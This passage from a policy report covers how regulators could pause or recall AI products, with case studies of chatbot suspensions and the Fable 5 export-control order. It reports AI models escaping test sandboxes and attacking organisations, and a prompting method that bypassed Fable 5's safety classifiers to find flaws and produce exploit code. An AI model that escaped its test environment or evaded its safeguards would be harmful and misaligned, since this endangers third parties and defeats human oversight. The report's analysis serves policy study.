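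Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This ban is much easier to apply because an authority can check for such material by looking at what the system produces.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

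In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

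On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on 6 December.

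The legal dispute is over the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An agent that escapes from a simulation and breaks into a real company's computers is acting in the real world, but it fits the definition badly because nobody planned a trial there.

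The Commission argues that its powers cover such cases. It told Soares (2026) for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the makers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says the law applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They say the current rules do not cover research, testing or development.

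Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built on ideas such as placing something on the market. The Commission's case seems stronger for the duty to assess risks, which would mean little if it began only on the day of release. It is weaker for recall, because nobody can recall a model that is not on sale. If the Commission wins, the likely results are fines and compulsory safeguards. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that one such safeguard could be restricting internet access until the company has fixed the problem. He also points out that a company can respond to a restriction on one model by shutting it down and using another.

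### Product safety and data protection

Two older European laws do not depend on the AI Act's categories. One of them, the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied since December 2024 and lets national authorities order the withdrawal or recall of dangerous consumer products. Its preamble includes mental health among the risks from connected products. In that respect it suits companion bots better than the AI Act does, because an authority can act on the danger itself. But the regulation defines a product as an "item", and it is unclear whether software sold by itself counts as one. An authority that used the regulation against a chatbot could expect to have to defend that interpretation in court.

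European data-protection authorities can temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so such a ban can stop the service in the authority's country. In an emergency, one country's authority can act alone for up to three months. The company can appeal to a national court. Italy's authority has used these powers against Replika, ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which makes this the European power with the longest record of interrupting chatbots.

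The authority can issue such an order only for a breach of data law, such as having no valid legal basis for using people's messages or no effective age check. It could therefore act against a harmless bot with poor paperwork but not a harmful one that handled its data lawfully. A company can also satisfy the authority by correcting its privacy notices and age checks without changing how the bot responds to someone who is suicidal.

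### The United States

Bernstein wants a recall power for companion bots and acknowledges that none exists. The Consumer Product Safety Commission recalls toys and heaters, but its legal authority covers "articles", and it is doubtful whether that includes standalone software. The table shows the remaining ways to order an AI product off the market.

| Who acts | What they have to show | How they stop the product | How the company can contest it |
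|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | The product is a medical device, and there is a reasonable probability that it would cause serious harm to health or death | An order to stop distribution, followed by a recall order | A hearing at the agency, then federal court |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A deceptive practice, or one likely to cause substantial injury that users cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh | A case before the agency, or a federal court injunction | A federal appeals court |
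| State attorney general | A breach of state consumer-protection law or of a specific chatbot law | A lawsuit | The state's appeal courts |
| Private plaintiff | For an order before trial, that they will probably win, that waiting would do irreparable harm, and that the order is fair and in the public interest | An injunction against that company | An appeal, which can start before the trial |
| Commerce Department | A national-security or foreign-policy reason to control exports of the technology | A licence requirement | Mostly within the department, with little review by courts |

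The FDA has the closest thing to a drug-style recall, but the intended-use rule excludes most chatbots from its authority. If a company sells a bot as a treatment for depression without authorisation, the FDA doesn't have to prove that the bot has hurt anyone, because selling an unauthorised device is illegal. The agency can warn the company and then ask a court for an injunction. The company can often avoid this by deleting the medical claim without changing the bot.

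The FTC's test for an unfair practice effectively weighs benefits against risks, and it applies whatever the maker intended. The agency has used this test, or the rule against deception, to stop companies from using AI. In a 2023 settlement, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, after the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. A year earlier, it made the diet company WW delete models built with children's data. Neither case involved a chatbot.

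In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information about their companion bots. If the FTC brought a case against one of them, the company would argue that users can avoid injury by closing the app. That argument is weak when the user is a child or has developed delusions from talking to the bot.

In a private lawsuit, a court can order changes to a product as well as award damages. In their complaint, Adam Raine's parents asked the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages and end conversations about self-harm automatically. But an injunction binds only the companies in the case, and judges are poorly placed to check whether an updated model still complies.

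Under export controls, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it gives foreigners access to a technology, including foreigners living in the United States. It can do this by letter to a single company. A company that cannot reliably tell which of its users are American may have to shut the product down for everyone. The government used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The department can act fast, but only on grounds of national security or foreign policy, so this power would not help a family whose child was in danger from a companion bot. The department also does not have to publish its evidence, whereas the FDA did so in the case of the chikungunya vaccine.

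### New York's shutdown penalty

A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will give the state the closest thing in the country to a removal power aimed at chatbots. The law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, forbids 12 "unsafe" features when a companion bot talks to someone under 18. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that the attorney general can sue over violations and that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data.

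The law covers more than specialist companion bots. Its definition, quoted in the Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, includes generative AI that gives a user "ongoing, adaptive responses". With minors, such a bot may not claim to be human or to have feelings, flatter the user, present personal opinions, or encourage the user to keep secrets or avoid professional help. It also may not use what it learned about a child's health or private life in an earlier session. This last rule would change a product like ChatGPT considerably, since it could not use what a teenager had confided the day before.

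The law lists forbidden features, so the attorney general does not have to prove that a bot made anyone ill. A transcript would often be enough to show a violation. But the law does not define flattery, and a tutoring bot that tells a pupil "good work" might violate it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that such wording leaves it unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The trade group Tech:NYC also called the language vague, according to The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots*.

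Other states are relying on broader laws. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection statutes, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults. California's governor signed a law in September requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Drug makers submit similar evidence, but under California's law no official has to approve it before the product goes on sale.

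### Bills in Congress

The federal bills on children and chatbots also depend mostly on lawsuits. The GUARD Act is still a bill. The version introduced in 2025 would let the Attorney General sue companies that give minors access to companion bots, ask a court to stop them, and seek penalties of up to $100,000 per violation. It would not give any agency the power to recall a bot or to decide that a redesigned one was safe.

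Other bills have got further, but the two chambers still disagree. The House passed the KIDS Act, a package of online-safety rules, by 266 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. The Senate's counterpart, the Kids Online Safety Act, would make platforms take reasonable care to prevent harms such as suicidal behaviour and compulsive use. The House version drops that duty, and the Senate bill's main sponsors reject the change. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Senator Rand Paul then blocked an attempt to pass the Senate bill quickly before the November elections.

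Senators have introduced at least two more chatbot bills. John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act in June (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Another bill, by Andy Kim and Jon Husted, would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic conversations with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

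The clearest suspension powers are in the proposals about catastrophes, such as Anthropic's draft bill, which would not cover a bot that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

### Are a chatbot's answers speech?

Any American power to approve or remove chatbots will face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone has heard it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state needs strict safeguards if it requires a board to approve films before cinemas show them. The censor must go to court and prove its case, and the court must decide promptly. In drug approval, by contrast, the maker carries the burden of proof and waits about ten months. If a chatbot's answers have the same protection as a film, courts would almost certainly strike down an FDA-style system for them.

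Laws meant to protect children can also fail in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court found that the state's studies showed a correlation between the games and aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. Most of the evidence linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness has the same weakness.

Supporters of regulation reply that they want to control a product's design. Bernstein argues that lasting memory, simulated affection and flattery are functional features, like a car's brakes. If courts accept this, they would apply a more lenient standard and uphold a rule that serves an important public purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary.

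Her main authority is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the bot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive speech.

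Bernstein cites the case to show that courts have so far declined to treat companion bots' output as protected speech. That is accurate but makes the ruling sound firmer than it was. Judge Conway left the question open for later in the case, and no appeals court reviewed her ruling because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Bernstein's other example is a California case in which a jury in March 2026 found Meta and YouTube negligent for the addictive design of their platforms. The verdict helps the design argument, but it does not bind other courts. It also concerned how the platforms presented other people's posts, whereas a chatbot's most dangerous feature may be the words it produces, which are harder to call design.

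New York's law suggests where courts might draw the line between regulating a product and regulating speech. Its ban on carrying a child's confidences from one session to the next concerns how the product works. A court could treat its bans on flattery and personal opinions as censorship of particular messages, because they restrict what the product may say. An industry association has already complained that the law restricts free expression, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots für Minderjährige beschränkt*. A law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it regulated memory, hours of use, age checks and crisis referrals rather than tone.

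In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court accepted the law because Congress was acting over foreign control of users' data, not over the videos. Courts could uphold a recall based on failed safety tests for similar reasons, although some tests would have to judge what a bot writes. A judge may readily accept a rule against bots giving suicide methods to a child but be much more reluctant to accept one against bots being too agreeable.

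Companies may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided, such as users' posts on a forum. The law fits chatbots poorly because they compose their own answers, though a company could argue that users wrote the prompts and, on Character.AI, many of the characters. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case.

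A company that defends its bot's words as its own protected speech weakens its claim under Section 230 that somebody else provided them. Section 230 is a bigger problem for states than for Congress because it overrides inconsistent state laws, whereas Congress could write an exception into any recall law it passed.

### Providers in other countries

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated text of the amended law, shows that the AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based. But European regulators would have trouble collecting a fine from a firm with no European office and no payments from European customers to seize. American regulators would have the same trouble with a companion bot run from abroad.

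Bernstein proposes regulating the companies that connect such a firm to its users. Apple and Google distribute the great majority of apps to Americans, and the law could make them remove any companion bot that broke the rules. Congress did this with TikTok, threatening app stores with penalties of up to $5,000 for each user who got the app through them. Apple and Google removed it in January 2025 and restored it the following month, after the new administration assured them that it would not enforce the law. In the meantime, people who already had the app could keep using it, so removing a bot from the app stores would do least for users already attached to it.

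Anyone can also open a chatbot in a web browser, without an app store. The government could order internet providers to block the site, but users can get around that with a virtual private network, which hides where they are. App-store rules would still matter for children, because such rules make a bot harder to find and install.

Governments can also act against a product through payment firms. A 2006 American law required banks and card companies to block payments to illegal gambling sites. Several large poker sites left the American market, but others kept taking bets until federal prosecutors seized their web addresses in 2011. Blocking payments would hurt a companion bot that charges a monthly subscription more than one funded by advertising.

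Neither measure affects someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it at home. Few lonely 14-year-olds will do that while they can easily find a bot online, but the software is getting simpler to install. Bernstein accepts that enforcement will be imperfect and argues that it only has to change the incentives of most companies that want American customers. This is probably right for companion bots, because each user who stays away is one fewer person at risk. Imperfect enforcement would be little reassurance for a model that could help someone make a weapon, since a single copy in the wrong hands might be enough to cause serious harm.

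## What happened when AI products were paused

Since 2023, governments and companies have interrupted AI products, or parts of them, at least seven times. No regulator had first weighed the benefits of any of these products against the risks, as the FDA does with medicines. GPT-4o's retirement and Character.AI's age limit were not strictly pauses, because neither had a planned end, but they provide much of the evidence on how people react to losing a chatbot.

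| Product | Trigger | Who decided | How long | What changed before the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Doubts about the legal basis for using people's data | Italy's data-protection authority | About four weeks | OpenAI answered the authority's privacy concerns |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | The launch of its successor, GPT-5 | OpenAI | A few days | Nothing; OpenAI gave way to protests |
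| Open-ended chat for under-18s on Character.AI, November 2025 | Lawsuits over harm to children | Character.AI | No planned return | Teenagers got other features instead |
| Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | The three governments | Up to about three weeks | Promises of tighter controls on images |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI's move to newer models | OpenAI | No planned return | No return |
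| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A suspected way round Fable 5's safeguards | US Commerce Department | 19 days for Fable 5 | A new safeguard, and promises to the government |
| Waymo's driverless freeway rides, November 2026 | Cars that drove into a closed construction zone | California, then Waymo in other states | Still in force a week later | No return by then |

### Why the government stopped Claude Fable 5

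Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both products use the same model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small number of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and they used it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations. If a request seemed to ask for help with hacking, the classifiers stopped the model from answering, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

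On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, wherever they lived. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers use the models remotely and the rules do not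 control remote access.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. They had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Nobody has publicly reported an attack using this method. The government therefore acted on a suspected risk, which can be reasonable when the feared harm is very large.

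Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. The department has not published the evaluation.

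### Anthropic's account

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in playing down the danger. It had recently filed confidentially to go public, and a funding round in May had valued it at $965 billion. It was also in court against the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the bypass narrow and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of it. A second post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reported that several weaker models, including two from rival companies, found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Every model Anthropic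 tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

If those tests are right, the suspension did little to hold back hackers, who could have used any of the other models. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

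Even so, officials had a better case for a short pause than Anthropic acknowledged. On 12 June nobody could rule out that a foreign intelligence service, with more time than Amazon's researchers had, could develop the method into a way of reaching the model's full hacking ability. That risk supports a pause of days, while investigators try to extend the method on a private copy of the model. It doesn't justify keeping the pause until 1 July, unless the tests found something the government has not disclosed.

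The administration may also have asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites Politico reporting that it did and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

### The return and its cost

The department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which let organisations on an attached list use the model without an export licence, while all others still needed one. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

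*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises another letter, in which Lutnick set out the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

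The change users noticed was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained with the government's help. Anthropic says it blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also says the department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic does not expect ever to stop every bypass, so it would not have made sense for the government to wait for a perfect safeguard, just as the FDA did not wait for Tysabri to be free of risk.

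The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, because attackers can make the same requests as ordinary programmers, such as asking the model to check a login page for mistakes. Making a classifier stricter stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate work.

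Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the classifier would block, so nobody outside the company can compare the added blocking with the risk it removed. After the relaunch, users on Reddit and elsewhere complained that the filters blocked much of their development work, according to it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic relaxed the safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It is unclear from the percentage alone whether the company had learned to tell attackers from programmers more accurately or had decided to accept more risk. A regulator that had made the classifier a condition of the product's return would want to know which.

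### A pause without a public standard

Besides objecting to the lack of a public standard, the Cato Institute argued that this process was in some ways worse than formal licensing. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted, and the public learned about the alleged bypass from the press. Cato also saw no way to challenge the decision and warned that an administration could use such powers to punish companies it disliked.

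That suspicion was plausible, since President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes people who blamed the company, including the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if a company calls its product a munition in every press release, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

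Cato's comparison is slightly too generous to the FDA, which also gets most unsafe drugs off the market through requests and private talks. The difference appears when the FDA compels a company to act. Courts and critics could read the reasons for suspending phenformin and the chikungunya vaccine, but the Commerce Department has published nothing similar about Fable 5. Kessler told the committee that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

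Officials had good reason to keep the bypass secret, but they could have published the level of danger that justifies a suspension. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs, and how easily people could discover it. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon method would score very low on added ability. A government could adopt such a scale, but it would have to choose the threshold for suspension itself, because the companies drafting the scale sell the products at risk of being suspended.

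Even without a standard, the order affected other companies. Kessler said they now knew his department had tools to limit the spread of their models. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not the best process. Drug makers also adapt to the FDA's power to reject their products, but the FDA publishes what it expects of them.

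### Where Fable 5's users went

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension to study what happens when programmers lose a strong model. On GitHub, a site for sharing and storing code, a developer proposes a change to a project through a pull request, and someone then accepts, or merges, the change. Anthropic's coding tool can record in the pull request which model helped, so Hua could follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days.

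In those three days, 82% of their labelled requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, fewer than 1% did, and about 75% named Opus 4.8. Users moved to the older model within about a day.

Hua then compared the developers with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. After accounting for changes that affected both groups, the share of requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available. The margin of error ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the real effect could be zero. The developers opened about 5.0 requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out.

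This is the best available evidence on what is lost when an AI product is paused, and it suggests that these users lost little. But the study could not have detected every kind of loss. The developers were already getting about 93% of their requests merged before Fable 5 appeared, mostly by approving their own work, so a better model could barely raise that figure. Fable 5 might have saved them time or improved their code without changing the merge rate. They also had only three days to come to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 was a close substitute. Nobody has measured the effect on the organisations that lost Mythos 5, some of which were using it to find weaknesses before attackers did.

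Many users did not go back to Fable 5 after the pause. In the two weeks after its return, only 27% of the group's labelled requests named it. The stricter filter may have put people off, but Anthropic had also limited how much subscribers could use the model before paying extra, so the low figure can't be attributed to the pause alone.

Some customers may have moved to other companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week Fable 5 launched to 17.6% in the last full week of the suspension. The share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

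The suspension may have had a smaller effect than the fall in Anthropic's share suggests. The share was 19.1% before Fable 5 came out, so about half of the fall only returned it to that level. Total traffic also grew by about a third over the month, and by the post's numbers Anthropic was handling roughly a fifth more text in late June than in early June. Z.ai released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and it would have won customers even without the suspension. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week before the order.

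### Losing a companion

A programmer can replace one coding model with another in an afternoon, but people who use a chatbot as a friend or partner describe the change as a loss. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from most accounts without warning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest that followed on X. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One student told OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A user who ran a creative business complained of losing a partner without notice. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

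The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, all taking part in a public protest in English, so the percentages don't measure how common such grief was among ChatGPT's users. Lai also found that posts describing a forced loss of choice were more likely to demand rights, but this is a correlation among people who were already angry.

Earlier cases were similar. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and Lai cites research in which users compared the change to their companion's death. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to rebuild their companion on a different service. Those who thought it could exist only on Soulmate grieved as if it had died. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reports that users in a Reddit community about AI partners described similar grief when GPT-5 arrived. Some recreated their companion by giving the new model detailed instructions,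 while others found that its personality was lost. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls this kind of grief ambiguous, because the companion may still be available but no longer seem like itself.

OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before it permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though at ChatGPT's size that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Protests resumed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who saw users' attachment to the model as a safety problem, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Protest is therefore a poor measure of a product's value, but regulators can't dismiss it, since a few of the patients on phenformin did need the drug.

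These studies show that some people were really distressed, but not how many, for how long, or whether the distress led to serious harm. Reports of individual deaths would not show whether it did, because among 500,000 people who lost a chatbot, about four would probably die by suicide in the following month anyway. People could blame such deaths on the chatbot while it is available and on its removal afterwards. A company could learn much more by closing a product to different groups of users on randomly chosen dates and comparing those who had lost access with those who still had it.

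### Character.AI and teenagers

On 29 October 2025, after several families had sued, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited these users to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually, according to Fortune (2025). It also introduced a new age-checking system. Australia's eSafety Commissioner confirms that teenagers can still use the service to make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

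Jodi Halpern, a bioethics scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, worried about teenagers who had relied on the bots. She asked the state's public health department to warn parents to watch their children's mental health in the following weeks. *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that the department did not reply to KQED's questions about a warning. The company said it had announced the change widely to give users time to adjust.

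There seem to be no published figures on whether any teenagers came to harm or where they went. Some may have gone back to their friends and others to companion apps with weaker safeguards, so nobody can say whether the measure made teenagers safer overall. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates welcomed the decision, but that it raised questions about how the company would check ages and about harms on other platforms.

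The age limit also ended harmless uses. *How do teens really use AI companions* (The Week, 2026), written by researchers who studied young people's experiments with AI characters, reported that much of the activity was playful and creative. Many of the people who made characters for the site were young. A narrower restriction might have removed romantic or therapeutic conversations and kept the tools for writing stories, but Vals AI found in its tests that models often slip into those roles through fiction.

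### When one country blocks a chatbot

Italy's order against ChatGPT took effect on 1 April 2023 and ended in late April. Because the ban applied in only one country, researchers could compare people in Italy with people in neighbouring countries. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) initially reported that some Italian developers' releases of new software fell by about half in the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later, but the figure is still widely quoted.

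The new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), examined more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days of the pause, possibly because they had been wasting time on wrong answers from ChatGPT. Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week. The two studies measured output differently and over a very short period, and they agree only that any loss was far less than half.

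Italians found ways round the order. Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier paper showed a rise in Google searches about virtual private networks and in the use of Tor, software that hides where a person is connecting from. People who kept using ChatGPT through these tools would also make the ban look less harmful than it was.

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. The evidence was much clearer than in the Fable 5 case, and the governments could name the behaviour that had to stop. The pictures themselves were the harm and anyone could check whether Grok still made them, so officials did not need a controlled study. All three had restored access by early February, after promises of stronger safeguards.

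The American order had the widest reach of these pauses. The FDA's suspension of the chikungunya vaccine applied only in the United States, and Europeans could still get it, but Washington's order against Anthropic also ended access to Fable 5 in Europe. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. A country that relies on foreign models can lose access to them without its own regulators having any say.

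### How a software pause differs from a drug recall

A drug recall takes time to pass through wholesalers and pharmacies, and patients may still have pills at home, whereas Anthropic stopped almost all use of Fable 5 within a day. Such speed helps when the danger is great, but people who need time to stop have no leftover supply. Unlike patients on phenformin, Fable 5's users had no notice, although they could switch to Opus 4.8. Companies can reduce the disruption by keeping an older version available, as OpenAI did when it brought back GPT-4o.

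A company can also repair software remotely, as carmakers do in some recalls, but showing that the repair made the product safer requires new evidence. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add warnings to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and sent the change over the internet. Four months later the federal road-safety agency opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The agency had found about 20 crashes involving cars with the update, and drivers could reverse part of the change.

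Waymo's pause in November 2026 shows that a software restriction can be narrow. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then stopped driverless freeway rides in every state. A week later, Fortune reported that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

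Even this limited pause may have reduced safety. Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. It opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of those miles were on ordinary streets and provide little evidence about freeway safety. If the cars are safer on freeways too, the pause led some passengers to ride with more dangerous drivers.

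### Models that nobody can switch off

Every product in the table runs on its maker's computers or, in Waymo's case, in cars the company controls. A pause could remove an open-weight model only from the websites and companies that offer it, and downloaded copies would keep working. A patient who ignores a drug recall eventually runs out of pills, but someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it indefinitely and copy it for other people.

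GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model whose licence lets almost anyone use and change it. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, it detected software vulnerabilities better than Anthropic's coding tool in a test by the security firm Semgrep. The Commerce Department could not have done to GLM-5.2 what it did to Fable 5, even if Amazon's researchers had found something far worse.

After the suspension, more American businesses began to discuss open models, partly because nobody can withdraw them at short notice. The most capable ones are Chinese, and Fortune (2026) noted in July that the US government might still stop American companies from using them. People attached to a companion bot have a similar reason to run one at home, where no company can change its personality or shut it down. If hosted products disappear without warning or explanation, more users are likely to run models themselves, and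 regulators will have no company that they can order to fix those models.

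## Costs, competition and the alternatives to approval

People can complain when they lose a chatbot they already use, but those waiting for a regulator to approve one often don't know what they are missing, so the losses from delay are easier to overlook. Economists have debated such losses for medicines for more than fifty years, and opponents of an FDA for AI rely heavily on their work.

### The two errors

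A regulator that has to decide on imperfect evidence can make two kinds of mistake.

| | The product does more good than harm | The product does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator allows it | Correct decision | Error: people are hurt, and they or their families can often name the product |
| The regulator withholds it | Error: people go without, and few of them ever find out | Correct decision |

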